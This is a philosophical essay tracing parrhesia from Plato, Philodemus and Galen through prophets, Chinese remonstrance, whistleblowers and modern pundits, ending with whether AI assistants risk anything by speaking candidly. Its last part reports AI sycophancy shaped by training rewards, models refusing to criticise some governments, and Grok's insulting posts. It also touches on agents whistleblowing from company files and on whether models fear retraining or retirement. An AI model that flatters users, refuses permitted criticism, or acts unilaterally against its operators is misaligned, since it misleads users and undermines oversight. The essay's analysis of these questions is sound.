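Plato's *Laches* opens with two fathers, Lysimachus and Melesias, who can't judge the experts. They are the undistinguished sons of famous Athenians and want their own sons to be better educated than they were. They have just watched a display by Stesilaus, who teaches fighting in heavy armor, and they don't know whether his art is worth learning. They ask two generals, Nicias and Laches, who disagree. Foucault points out that people who are not well educated themselves are poorly placed to recognize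 a good teacher, and that here even experience doesn't settle the matter.

All four turn to Socrates. Nicias warns the others that however a conversation with Socrates begins, it ends with the other person having to explain how he lives. Foucault calls Socrates a *basanos*, or touchstone, a black stone that people rubbed with gold to learn from the streak whether the gold was genuine. Socrates asks for the reasons behind a person's way of life, rather than a confession or a life story, and finds out whether the life agrees with those reasons.

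The others then need a reason to trust Socrates as the touchstone. Laches has one because he saw how Socrates behaved at the battle of Delium. He says he loves to hear a man talk about virtue if the man lives up to his words, but if the man doesn't, the better he talks, the more Laches hates it. A sophist, one of the professional teachers of the time, might give a beautiful speech about courage without having any. Laches admits that he has never heard Socrates in discussion and knows him only by his deeds. That makes the evidence better, because Socrates didn't fight at Delium to support an argument he would make about education years later.

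Socrates' behavior is still evidence about his character, not his knowledge. By the end of the dialogue nobody, including Socrates, has defined courage, but the fathers want him to teach their sons anyway. In Atack's translation, Laches calls Socrates worthy of other people's frankness, but on that reading too, Laches trusts him because of how he has behaved.

The Epicureans thought that a school could train people to criticize one another well. Philodemus, who taught in Italy, based his treatise *On Frank Criticism* on his notes from the lectures of his teacher, Zeno of Sidon. Vesuvius buried a copy at Herculaneum in AD 79, and about half of it survives in charred fragments. Philodemus compared frankness to medicine, and Glad points out that the comparison also allowed for failure, since even a good teacher can misjudge a pupil.

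Philodemus advised teachers to be gentle with a "weak" pupil, who is obedient but unsure of himself, but thought that a "strong" one, who resists correction, may need harsh frankness more than once. The teacher can mix praise with blame, or pretend that the pupil's mistake was someone else's or even his own. He should say "dearest" and "sweetest" unless he is disappointed in a pupil or showing strong annoyance. He should not criticize constantly or pick on every slip. This kind of frankness takes a lot of technique, and a teacher who pretends that a pupil's mistake was his own is using artifice, which Foucault's parrhesiast is supposed to avoid.

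Philodemus therefore had to say who could be trusted with these techniques. In a passage quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *An Unbridled Tongue* (2017), the right critic has good will, studies philosophy seriously, doesn't care what people think of him and never jeers or flatters. The wrong one has "an unbridled tongue" and takes offense at trifles. Philodemus also discusses how a teacher can recognize a pupil who only pretends to take criticism well. Eminent people were especially difficult, because everyone had always spoken to them graciously and they attributed any criticism to envy.

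Cribiore, in *Notes from Athens*, doubts that the system worked as well as its admirers think. The fragments contain many warnings against angry, arrogant or unjust teachers, and she infers that the school had encountered them. This is plausible but not certain, since a handbook may include warnings against rare faults. Some pupils were ashamed to be corrected in front of classmates who might laugh at them. Others ran to the teacher to report what a friend had said or done, hoping to win favor, and so used frankness about one person to flatter another. Cribiore also questions whether there were ever two Epicurean camps, one harsh and one gentle, as Glad and others have supposed. She thinks the differences could reflect different teachers and pupils.

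### Galen's stranger

The physician Galen, writing in the second century AD, agreed with Plutarch that self-love blinds people to their own faults, but he didn't think a friend was the best cure. In *On the Passions and Errors of the Soul*, in a passage Foucault quotes at length, he advises readers to listen for the name of someone in town whom people praise for flattering nobody. If this man lives a disciplined life and doesn't greet the rich and powerful by name, visit them or dine with them, he will probably tell the truth. Galen tells readers to take him aside, ask which passions he sees in them, such as anger or envy, and promise to be more grateful than if he had cured them of an illness.

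The critic should also be fairly old and at least as rich as you are, because a poorer man might hope to gain by flattering you. Foucault notes that a Cynic would have found this ridiculous, since Cynics thought nobody attached to wealth could be wise. The critic doesn't have to be a doctor. You should question him before relying on him, and be suspicious if he congratulates you.

Foucault thought Galen was the first to say that the truth-teller need not be a friend and should preferably be a stranger, someone who neither loves you nor hates you. But in the passage Foucault quotes, Galen adds that it takes long association to learn what kind of man the critic is, so a critic who begins as a stranger is unlikely to still be one by the time he is judged fit for the job.

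Galen's advice is difficult to reconcile with Foucault's Berkeley definition, in which courage is the sign of sincerity. Plato was believable at Syracuse because he had so much to lose by offending Dionysius, whereas Galen's critic, like Carneades' horse, is believable because he has nothing to gain by flattery. The critic also has very little to lose by being frank, since he is rich, he doesn't depend on you, and you have asked for his opinion and promised to thank him for it. Foucault calls him a parrhesiast even though he barely meets Foucault's own requirement of danger.

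Danger and independence can both rule out the possibility that someone is speaking for personal gain. A speaker in danger risks harm by being honest, which is the idea behind what economists call a costly signal, and an independent speaker has nothing to gain from flattery. But a speaker can fake the danger. Ryczek (2020), in *Parezja*, describes how Jakub Górski, who taught rhetoric in sixteenth-century Kraków, explained the trick to students. The speaker pretends to be afraid of saying something that he knows his audience will enjoy. In Górski's example, taken from an ancient Roman handbook, a man tells a panel of judges that he hardly dares to say it, but he has lost a friend because of them. The friend had been attacking the judges, and the man valued their good opinion more than the friendship.

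Galen's method avoids this problem but has two others. A stranger with nothing at stake has little reason to bother criticizing you, whereas Plutarch's friend cares how your life turns out. And some listeners can't find an independent critic. Dionysius could punish anyone at Syracuse, so a frank speaker there had to take a risk whether or not it made him more convincing.

### Why a crowd found it harder

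An individual can follow Galen's advice and choose his critic carefully, but the Athenian assembly had to listen to whoever came forward or shout him down. Isocrates complained that Athenians looked for advisers wiser than themselves in their private business, but in public affairs preferred drunk speakers over sober ones, and preferred men who handed out public money over men who served the city at their own expense. Foucault observes that Isocrates distinguishes good orators from bad more by whether they are willing to oppose the people or say what the people want to hear than by the quality of their advice.

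This test has the same weakness as the test of danger, because a dishonest speaker can claim to pass either one. Demosthenes told the assembly that he ran a great risk by speaking frankly, and he may well have been right, but a flatterer or a slanderer could have said the same. Sunčič quotes a character sketch by Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus in which a man who speaks ill of everyone calls it free speech and democratic liberty. The assembly heard honest critics and practitioners of bad parrhesia make the same claims about themselves, and the people judging those claims were the ones being flattered.

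The "Old Oligarch", an anonymous critic of Athenian democracy, said the poor knew that many of their speakers were ignorant and vulgar, but reckoned that an ignorant man on their side would do them more good than a clever one who disliked them. He meant this as a sneer, but it isn't a stupid way to choose an adviser. Plutarch and Philodemus also wanted a critic to have good will, and Galen worried about what the adviser stood to gain. If the poor made a mistake, it was to treat good will as enough.

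On Foucault's reading, Plato in the *Republic* was less afraid that a bad speaker would mislead the city than that people who could say anything would also live however they liked, until the city had no common purpose. But Plato still saw a need for parrhesia. In the *Laws*, he says that even a city with good laws needs someone bold enough to tell the citizens how they ought to live.

### Luxon's three stages

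The political theorist Nancy Luxon has turned these ancient practices into a general account of how a truth-teller earns trust. In *Truthfulness, Risk, and Trust in the Late Lectures of Michel Foucault*, Luxon (2004) answers people who hold that claims to truth are only claims to power. She thinks Foucault's lectures offer a way to assess an authority even when nobody can be certain what the truth is. The speaker must first have some standing that doesn't depend on the listener, and then go through a test that involves risk. If he passes, the encounter ends in trust and a relationship in which he and his audience care about each other.

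Socrates in the *Laches* fits the model well. He had already earned his reputation at Delium, he cross-examined two famous generals who might have resented it, and the fathers ended up wanting to put their sons in his care. Agis would fail at the start, because he was a courtier competing for Alexander's gifts. An Athenian orator often had to establish his standing and take his risk in the same speech, which gave the audience little chance to check either. Galen's critic is harder to place, because he has plenty of standing but is tested only by some questions from a man who has promised to be grateful.

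The order of the stages matters because the listener checks the speaker's independence before his courage can impress him. But an independent and brave adviser can still be wrong, and a listener who has come to trust him may stop checking his advice. Philodemus partly allowed for this. He thought even the wise make mistakes, and in his school a teacher who corrected others could be corrected too, although he conceded that a wise man would sometimes not tolerate much frankness from his pupils.

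## Speaking truth to power after antiquity

The prophet Nathan, the best-known frank speaker in the Hebrew Bible, begins his rebuke of King David with a made-up story. In the second book of Samuel, David sleeps with Bathsheba, the wife of a soldier named Uriah. He then has Uriah killed by ordering his general to put him where the fighting is worst and pull the other men back. Nathan tells David about a rich man with large flocks who took a poor man's only lamb and cooked it for a guest. David is furious and says the rich man deserves to die. Nathan tells him, "You are the man," and David admits that he has sinned.

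David had already had one man killed to hide the affair, and Nathan's only protection was the king's belief that prophets spoke for God. Like Foucault's prophet, Nathan speaks in God's name and in a riddle, but he also accuses the king to his face, in two words of Hebrew. Foucault's plain speaker doesn't use techniques like the lamb story, which worked because David passed sentence before he knew the case was his own.

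Nathan kept his place at court, but the prophet Micaiah was jailed. When four hundred other prophets promised King Ahab victory in a war, Micaiah predicted disaster, and Ahab imprisoned him on bread and water. In *Powers and Prospects*, the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky treats Micaiah's fate as typical. He argues that the prophets honored by later generations suffered in their own time, while those respected in their own time were courtiers whom later generations called false prophets.

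The first Christians used the word parrhesia for their own preaching. In the Acts of the Apostles, the council in Jerusalem is surprised to find parrhesia in Peter and John, who are uneducated men, and orders them to stop teaching about Jesus. They refuse. Hull (2018) explains in *The Banality of Cynicism* that Foucault thought the supreme Christian parrhesiast was the martyr, who testifies to the truth whatever the danger. Parrhesia also meant a believer's confidence before God, and martyrs had no other protection.

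Foucault argued that the Church came to distrust this confidence and replaced it with "trembling obedience" to God and his representatives. The novice monk who had to disclose every thought to his adviser belongs to this later Christianity. Foucault thought only the mystics kept the older confidence alive, but this is a little too sweeping, because some bishops went on criticizing rulers. John Chrysostom, archbishop of Constantinople, attacked the luxury of the imperial court and died in exile in 407.

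### Criticism as an official duty

Imperial China made criticizing the ruler part of some officials' jobs. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius says that an emperor with seven ministers willing to remonstrate would keep his empire even if he had lost the right way. Governments appointed remonstrance officials to object to the emperor's decisions and censors to investigate the rest of the bureaucracy. Later dynasties largely merged the two jobs.

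A critic of the emperor still differed from Foucault's chairman, who says what his office requires. The office only required objections in general. An official could easily keep to safer subjects, so he needed courage to choose the objection that would enrage the emperor.

Protection for ministers who criticized the emperor depended on custom and on his temper. The Tang emperor Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649, was famous for tolerating criticism from his minister Wei Zheng, though he reportedly left one audience swearing to kill him. In the same story, the empress put on her court dress and congratulated her husband, saying that only an enlightened ruler has such honest ministers. According to a later tradition, the founder of the Song dynasty swore that his heirs would never execute scholars for what they wrote to the throne. This would have been a parrhesiastic pact for a whole dynasty,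 although here too only the emperor could enforce it.

The most celebrated remonstrance came from Hai Rui, a minor official in the Ministry of Revenue whose post didn't require him to criticize the emperor. In 1566 he wrote to the Jiajing emperor, who had neglected the government for years while he sought immortality. Hai Rui told him that people were punning on the name of his reign, which sounded like the words for every house being stripped clean. Hai Rui had already bought a coffin and said goodbye to his family. When the emperor shouted for someone to seize him before he escaped, a eunuch told the emperor about the coffin and said Hai Rui wasn't going to run. Hai Rui went to prison and got out only because the emperor died a few months later.

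In the spring of 1959, Mao Zedong told Communist officials to learn from Hai Rui. That summer his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticizing the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialization that was already causing famine. Mao had the letter copied for the other leaders and then removed Peng from office.

### The Quaker slogan and Chomsky's objection

The phrase "speak truth to power" owes much of its fame to *Speak Truth to Power*, a 1955 pamphlet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organization. *Speak Truth to Power* argued that military power could no longer protect freedom or provide security, and that the United States should answer Soviet communism with nonviolence. It attributed its title to a charge given to Quakers in the eighteenth century. The historian Clayborne Carson instead credits the title to the civil rights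 organizer Bayard Rustin, one of the pamphlet's writers, and says Rustin adapted it from a saying of Muhammad.

The writers risked much less than Hai Rui did, and their main problem was getting anyone to listen. They complained that even people who respected pacifists thought them irrelevant to foreign policy. Ingle's retrospective on the pamphlet, *Speak Truth to Power* (1985), reports that only 25,000 copies were printed and that it had little influence at first. By contrast, *Hot pacifism and cold war* (2009) ranks the pamphlet among the most important pacifist statements of the century.

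Rustin had more to lose than his colleagues because a 1953 arrest had made his homosexuality public, and opponents could have used it against the pamphlet. The pamphlet didn't list him as an author. The American Friends Service Committee added his name in 2010 and said it regretted the omission.

The Palestinian-American critic Edward Said took the phrase as the title of a BBC lecture in 1993. In *The Reith Lectures*, Said (1993) worried less about punishment than about professional habits. An intellectual who becomes an accredited specialist learns to write carefully, in jargon, for insiders. Said recommended the attitude of an amateur, who, unlike Galen's wealthy stranger, speaks up because he cares about causes and ideas. The hardship is partly social, and BBC Radio 4's summary of the lecture, *Speaking Truth To Power*, mentions the loneliness of questioning authority.

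Chomsky disliked the slogan "speak truth to power." He had protested and spent days in jail with Quaker friends who used it, but he thought they had picked the wrong audience. He considered it a waste of time to speak truth to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, or to the head of General Motors, because such people mostly know the truth already. He thought writers should take it to people who can do something about it, and should speak with them rather than to them. His example was the Indonesian occupation of East Timor, for which the United States had supplied arms. He thought Western writers should have told Western citizens about it, since pressure from them could have cut off the support. He made an exception for powerful people who step out of their institutional roles and act as ordinary moral agents. He still rejected the slogan in a later interview, *Intellectuals and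 the Responsibilities of Public Life* (Chomsky and Borofsky, 2001).

Part of this objection does not apply to the pamphlet. The Quakers said they were addressing power in three senses: high officials; the American people, whom they called the final reservoir of power; and the idea of power itself. They therefore included the audience Chomsky wanted. He could reply that most people who repeat the slogan mean only the officials.

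The powerful can know the facts of their own conduct without having judged it. Nathan told David nothing new about Uriah, but David had not yet judged himself as he would have judged another man. Chomsky's exception covers David, who for a moment stopped acting as a king, but a speaker can only find out whether a ruler will do that by speaking to him.

Other rulers really don't know the truth. In *Truth and Politics*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1967) argued that modern governments spread false images so widely that the people who invented them come to believe them too, and then feel more threatened by colleagues who insist on the facts than by the enemy. If she is right, a frank adviser can tell a leader something he no longer knows. That doesn't mean he will listen, and a leader who treats honest colleagues as enemies probably won't.

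### Arendt's outsider

Arendt wrote the essay after the quarrel over *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book about the trial of a Nazi official. She said people had told an amazing number of lies about what she had written and about the facts she had reported. Her main concern was factual truth, such as Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out. A mathematician might rediscover a lost theorem, but if everyone who knows a fact lies about it or forgets it, nobody can work it out again. In free countries, people get rid of facts in a milder way, by treating them as opinions. Arendt liked to tell how the French statesman Clemenceau was asked what future historians would say about the outbreak of the First World War. He said he didn't know, but he was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany.

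Foucault's parrhesiast usually takes part in politics, trying to change what a ruler or an assembly does. Arendt's truth-teller remains outside politics, like a judge, a historian or a reporter, and loses his standing if he joins a cause or tries to persuade. She made an exception for places where everyone lies about everything important. There, a person who simply states the facts has begun to act politically, whether he knows it or not.

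Arendt also thought that courage proves much less than the Greeks supposed. Socrates said it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, and he made the principle convincing by refusing to escape from prison. Nobody can make a factual claim convincing in this way. A man who stakes his life on one shows that he is brave, or perhaps stubborn, but a liar can be brave too, especially if he lies out of patriotism. In her view, then, a brave speaker may be insincere as well as mistaken.

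### Telling outsiders

Foucault's own activism in the 1970s was closer to Chomsky's advice than to Plato's visit to Syracuse. In 1971 he helped found the Groupe d'information sur les prisons, which sent questionnaires to French prisoners and their families and published what they said about conditions inside. The prisoners, who were speaking to the public, took the greater risk because their guards could punish them. The well-known intellectuals in the group had little to fear and could get the testimony into print. Foucault put himself in more danger in 1975, when he went to Madrid to protest against death sentences that Franco's government had imposed on its opponents. Shammas, in *The parrhesia of neo-fascism*, suggests that Foucault was imitating the Greek practice he admired, but he didn't lecture on it until several years later.

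A whistleblower tells outsiders about wrongdoing he learned of as an insider. Daniel Ellsberg worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, and had helped to write a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In 1969 he began photocopying its 7,000 pages. He offered the study to senators who opposed the war, but none made it public. He later recalled that he had also urged Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, to read it, and that Kissinger doubted there was anything to learn from it. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing the study, which became known as the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg gave himself up and faced charges that carried up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the case in 1973, after it came out that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

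Ellsberg's experience supports Chomsky. The Pentagon Papers had convinced him that several presidents had heard accurate, gloomy reports about the war and escalated it anyway, so he saw little point in giving the next one another private warning. Arendt, who wrote about the papers in 1971, put more weight on self-deception. She thought the intelligence agencies had often been right, but decision-makers had stopped paying attention to facts.

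Schwartz (2025), in *All this fearless speaking is really fearful screaming*, distinguishes the person a parrhesiast criticizes from the audience he speaks to benefit. Nathan criticized David for David's own benefit. Ellsberg criticized the government for the benefit of the public, which, unlike David, didn't know what had happened. Ellsberg therefore needed documents, and once people could read them, his courage and sincerity mattered much less. This answers Arendt's worry about courage, because the papers would have been equally good evidence if a coward had copied them.

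Disclosure also does more harm when it goes wrong. A king can correct a mistaken accusation he hears in private, but nobody can take back a published secret, which may hurt people who did nothing wrong. Ellsberg held back the volumes on peace negotiations for fear of disrupting the talks. (Developers face a version of this problem with AI agents that might report wrongdoing they find in a company's files.) Arendt's 1967 essay leaves such cases aside, remarking only that people who reveal real secrets have always been treated as traitors.

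The philosopher Abraham Mansbach has described whistleblowing as a late modern form of parrhesia. Ellsberg fits the description well because he criticized people with power over him when he could have kept quiet, thought he had a duty to speak, and publicly took responsibility for what he had done. Someone who leaks the same papers anonymously fits it less well, even if the risk is similar, because he doesn't openly stand behind the disclosure.

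### Whether protection ends parrhesia

Several countries now protect whistleblowers by law. The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids reprisals against most federal employees who report lawbreaking or gross waste, though it doesn't cover giving classified papers to a newspaper. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who go public if they have already reported the problem to the authorities and nobody acted in time. If such laws worked perfectly, whistleblowers would no longer be parrhesiasts in Foucault's sense, because, like his grammar teacher, they would risk nothing by telling the truth. In practice they still take a risk, because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss them and the law can't make colleagues friendly.

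Arendt approved of protecting people who tell the truth to those in power. She pointed out that governments set up and pay for courts and universities that tell them very unwelcome things, and that these institutions make truth much more likely to prevail in public. They depend on the government's good will, so they are never entirely safe. But a judge with a secure post may need little courage to rule against a minister, and the ruling is just as useful as one that took courage.

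Legal protection reduces the danger in parrhesia, but it also strengthens the duty to speak, because silence becomes harder to excuse. Chomsky argued that Soviet intellectuals who kept quiet about their government's crimes could at least plead fear, whereas Western intellectuals could not. Protection also makes a person's willingness to speak weaker evidence of honesty, so investigators have to check what the person says, as they should have done anyway. That seems a minor drawback, because very few people would report wrongdoing in a country that kept whistleblowers in danger to preserve their heroism.

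### Public figures who pose as fearless

Schwartz, a former journalist, is concerned with people who sound like parrhesiasts but aren't. He extends the idea of bad parrhesia to three kinds of speaker. Reckless speakers don't consider the harm they may do, duplicitous speakers hide how powerful they are, and unjust speakers misjudge the person they attack, usually by assuming that anyone from a powerful group must be powerful and can't suffer injustice.

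Schwartz's main example of duplicity is Tucker Carlson, the American television host, who presented himself as defending ordinary people against an immoral elite. Schwartz objects that Carlson was rich, had an enormous platform at Fox News until 2023, and was talking to his own viewers, whose fears he confirmed. In October 2022 Carlson interviewed the musician Kanye West, who defended wearing a shirt that said "White Lives Matter", a white supremacist slogan. Schwartz thinks that Carlson exploited West and risked little himself, while West was apparently sincere and later lost his standing. If so, West took a real risk for his opinions, but taking that risk did not make them true.

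Schwartz takes his example of an unjust speaker from the political left, citing a colleague who was in a dispute with him over money. The colleague, an immigrant, said Schwartz owed him the money because Schwartz was privileged. Readers have only Schwartz's account of the dispute. Schwartz is wrong to say that parrhesia was originally a Cynic term, since Euripides used it before there were any Cynics, but his remedy doesn't depend on the history. He thinks Americans have come to confuse fearlessness with hostility, and he recommends more listening, more honest questions and a calmer kind of frank speech that looks for agreement without giving up the truth.

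John Carvalho, in *Free Speech, Fearless Speech and the Problem of Parrhesia*, describes a similar problem but proposes nearly the opposite solution. He compares today's demagogues to the blustering speaker in Euripides' *Orestes*, and says they invent falsehoods to match what disaffected people already want to be true. Facts have little effect on such an audience. Carvalho therefore puts his hopes in modern equivalents of the Cynics, such as investigative reporters, late-night comedians and artists, who provoke people and hurt the pride of those who repeat the lies.

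Hull gives a reason to doubt that this would work. The Cynics lived scandalously in public so that anyone could check their lives against their words. Social media users are now all expected to live in public, so exposure no longer sets anyone apart, and frankness is easy to fake. Shammas adds that a fearless manner has never been exclusive to one political side. In 1939 the Nazi labor leader Robert Ley boasted that his movement told people the truth while priests consoled them, and Shammas thinks the far right has now taken over the left's old claim to say what nobody else dares.

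Schwartz's calmer style also carries risk, as he found when he tried it. In an Instagram post to his friends about the war in Gaza, he asked people not to claim that either Palestinian or Israeli culture was evil by nature. Muslim and Jewish friends both accused him of being afraid to tell the truth about the other side. Unlike Carlson, he had told his own audience something many of them didn't want to hear. He says more people supported him than objected, but the supporters wrote to him privately.

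## What an AI system could lose by speaking candidly

Schwartz risked some friendships with his post about Gaza, and Hai Rui bought a coffin before he wrote to the emperor. An AI assistant that tells a user his business plan is hopeless doesn't seem to risk anything. If that is right, its criticism, however useful, fails Foucault's best-known requirement for parrhesia, which is that the speaker takes a risk.

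In their 2026 essay *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, the philosophers Kim and Jo argue that people speak truthfully because their finite lives are at stake in what they say, and that a machine without a body, anxiety or a conscience has no such stake. Much of this comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the term "idle talk" for repeating what everyone says without having dealt with the matter oneself. Heidegger thought anxiety interrupts idle talk, because people who face their own death realize that nobody else can live their lives for them. Kim and Jo think a language model only recombines the internet's idle talk and has no self to reveal.

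They take from Foucault the idea that truth forms as a speaker cares for himself, and they use pain as an example. A doctor can give a standard description of pain, but someone in pain may not accept it as the truth about his own case. He describes his pain in his own words and recognizes that other people's may be different.

Foucault's Berkeley lectures strengthen the argument. He said that someone who risks death to tell the truth would rather be a truth-teller than "a living being who is false to himself". Plato had that choice at Syracuse, where he could have stayed silent and gone home safely. Whether a language model gives a user a blunt answer or a soothing one, the same model answers the next user. A more capable model would give better answers but would be no more mortal.

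Kim and Jo tie truth to a finite existence, which goes too far as a claim about truth in general. An assistant that tells a man his rash looks like shingles may be right, and he should see a doctor whether or not the assistant has a finite existence. Kim and Jo mean the speaker's bond with his words, which is close to what Lorenzini calls alethurgy. Their argument is harder to answer as a claim about risk, but Foucault never required a risk of death. The risk of losing a friend was enough, so a machine that can't die might still have something smaller to lose.

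*The ASIR Courage Model* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, putting human courage and an AI system's truthfulness under pressure into one mathematical framework. It looks for the conditions under which a speaker chooses truth over agreement. One variable, "relational gravity", stands for the relationship between speaker and listener, which can make truth-telling easier or harder. The outcome of each attempt changes the conditions for the next. This may be a good way to study sycophancy, but a speaker can be under pressure without being in danger. Training can push a model's answers toward agreement, and an equation could predict when the model will tell the truth instead, even if the model has nothing to lose.

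### Four possible losses

A loss counts as danger in Foucault's sense only if it is bad for the speaker and comes from the listener's hurt or anger. The speaker must also foresee the loss for facing it to show courage.

| Possible loss | Can the system foresee it? | Is it bad for the system? | Does it come from the listener's anger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low training score | Perhaps, if it can tell that it is in training | Unknown | Partly, but the rater is seldom the person criticized |
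| Retraining | In general terms | Unknown, and it depends on whether the system cares about anything | Sometimes |
| Withdrawal from service | In general terms | Unknown | Rarely |
| Users leaving | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Of the consequences candor could have for an AI system, a low training score looks most like a punishment. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the reward function used in training combines "politeness to persons" with "indifference to truth-conditions", so a candid answer may well score worse than a smooth one. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make similar answers less likely. The adjusted model needn't remember or fear anything, whereas a courtier whom Dionysius punished would have remembered it and been afraid the next time.

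A rater's anger also doesn't reach the model directly. In an essay for the Theopolis Institute, Bogumil Jarmulak points out that each rater's verdict is pooled with a million others and becomes part of a trend. By the time an assistant tells a father that his daughter may want to give up the piano, its developer has normally fixed the weights. The father's annoyance can affect the model only if the company collects it and uses it in later training.

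Retraining is more serious because a developer can aim it at one kind of answer. If Dionysius could have made Plato admire tyrants, Plato would have had good reason to fear that more than slavery. A model would have the same reason only if it cared about its values, and consistently giving certain answers doesn't establish that it does. But a listener's anger can lead to retraining, and companies have changed their models after officials complained.

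A model's withdrawal from service resembles death, but it is rarely caused by what the model said. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retires old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. In June it suspended access to two much newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) gives the reported reason as a US export-control directive that cited national security, not anything the models had said.

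Anthropic's *Deprecation commitments* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retiring a model doesn't mean deleting it. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* welcomes the promise as a precedent but argues that the case for it directly helping a model is weaker than it first seems. A model whose weights are stored but never run may be no better off than one whose weights have been deleted. It is also hard to say what would suffer the loss, since one model can hold thousands of conversations at once and ending one doesn't affect the others.

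Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. Kellogg (2025) quotes the company's report that the model expressed "generally neutral sentiments" about its retirement, though it asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. The model's remarks about itself come from the same training as its other answers, so its neutrality is only weak evidence that retirement does it no harm, just as begging to stay would have been weak evidence of harm. Anthropic lists harm to its models' welfare among the possible downsides of retirement, but nobody yet knows whether they have any welfare.

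Losing an angry user comes closest to Foucault's example of the friend. The father might close the window because of what the assistant said about him, and a language model can easily predict this. But a friend who speaks frankly would miss the person he loses. An assistant with no memory between conversations had no relationship with the father to lose, and one with memory doesn't obviously miss anyone. The developer loses a subscription, and the father is also worse off if he switches to a more agreeable assistant that helps him lengthen the practice sessions.

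### Who pays for a chatbot's words

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of the content produced by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) says the authorities identified about 50 posts and accused Grok of insulting President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, under laws that carry up to four years in prison. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and a minister said Turkey would ban Grok completely if necessary.

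Grok's posts were apparently much closer to bad parrhesia than to candor. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a pro-government news channel, which reported that Grok had posted vulgarities about Erdogan and his late mother. The case still shows who faces the consequences when a chatbot offends a government. For *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), Global Voices asked Grok how it was handling the ban, and it replied that it was "a bummer, but I'm not sweating it too much". xAI had to deal with the court and was removing posts. People in Turkey had more to fear. The same month, a court fined the journalist Furkan Karabay for posts that it said insulted the president, and the authorities detained Timur Soykan, who hosts a YouTube channel, over three tweets.

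India's dispute with Google in February 2024 involved something more like candor. A user had asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble*, Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Nover's *A warning from India* adds that Gemini cited as reasons the ruling party's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of critics and its violence toward religious minorities. Gemini was less forthcoming about other leaders. When the user asked the same about Donald Trump, it suggested a Google search, and Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reports that it was also cautious about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

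Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, accused Google of breaking the country's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. His ministry planned to formally demand an explanation. Google adjusted the model and said it was experimental and not entirely reliable, according to *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. On March 1 the government published an advisory that told other AI companies as well as Google to report within 15 days on how they were complying. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces the advisory to Gemini's answer and says it warned platforms against bias and against threatening the coming elections.

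Gemini was answering a user's question about Modi, so the person who got angry was not the person it was talking to. Ellsberg was in a similar position when he gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, except that he faced prison himself.

Officials in the United States have also objected to chatbots' answers. Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to a company about a ranking by its chatbot that he thought unfair to Trump. He called the answer objectively wrong, citing Trump's Jewish family ties and his decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The free-speech organization FIRE says Bailey never sued, but the threat no doubt put considerable pressure on the company to change its chatbot's answers.

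In a newer case, a government's own chatbot contradicted it. Trump launched an assistant on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes its first two days. Asked on the first day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. Asked again on the second day, it said it did not comment on past elections, though it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under his predecessor, Joe Biden, had been the worst ever. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and it is unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. If they did, the episode resembles Dionysius's court, although the adviser was altered rather than sent away. The loss fell on citizens who asked about the election on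 the second day, because the chatbot no longer told them what the official assessments had found.

There may be other cases that the public doesn't know about. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise it on content decisions, asked 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether they had tried to influence chatbots' answers or obtain users' conversations. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written by a member of the board, reports that none of them supplied the information. Many said they had none or had no policy on the matter, which may be true. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held any, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. AI companies publish figures on official requests for users' data, but almost nothing about what governments want.

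Users can also lose candid answers without any official complaint. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models were more likely to refuse to criticize restrictive governments than permissive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles III but refused to write one criticizing the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. A Thai student in Chicago who wanted to criticize her king would therefore get less help than an American roommate who wanted to criticize Trump, although no Thai court could easily reach either of them. The board did not establish why the models refused, and it warns that models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable.

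In most of these disputes the company had to answer for the chatbot's words, and the law is likely to hold companies responsible too. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law should treat AI systems as agents without legal personality and make their conduct attributable to identifiable human principals. If a minister threatened a developer over an accurate answer and the developer kept it available, Foucault could recognize the risk, but the people who made that decision would bear it.

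### What risk tells the listener

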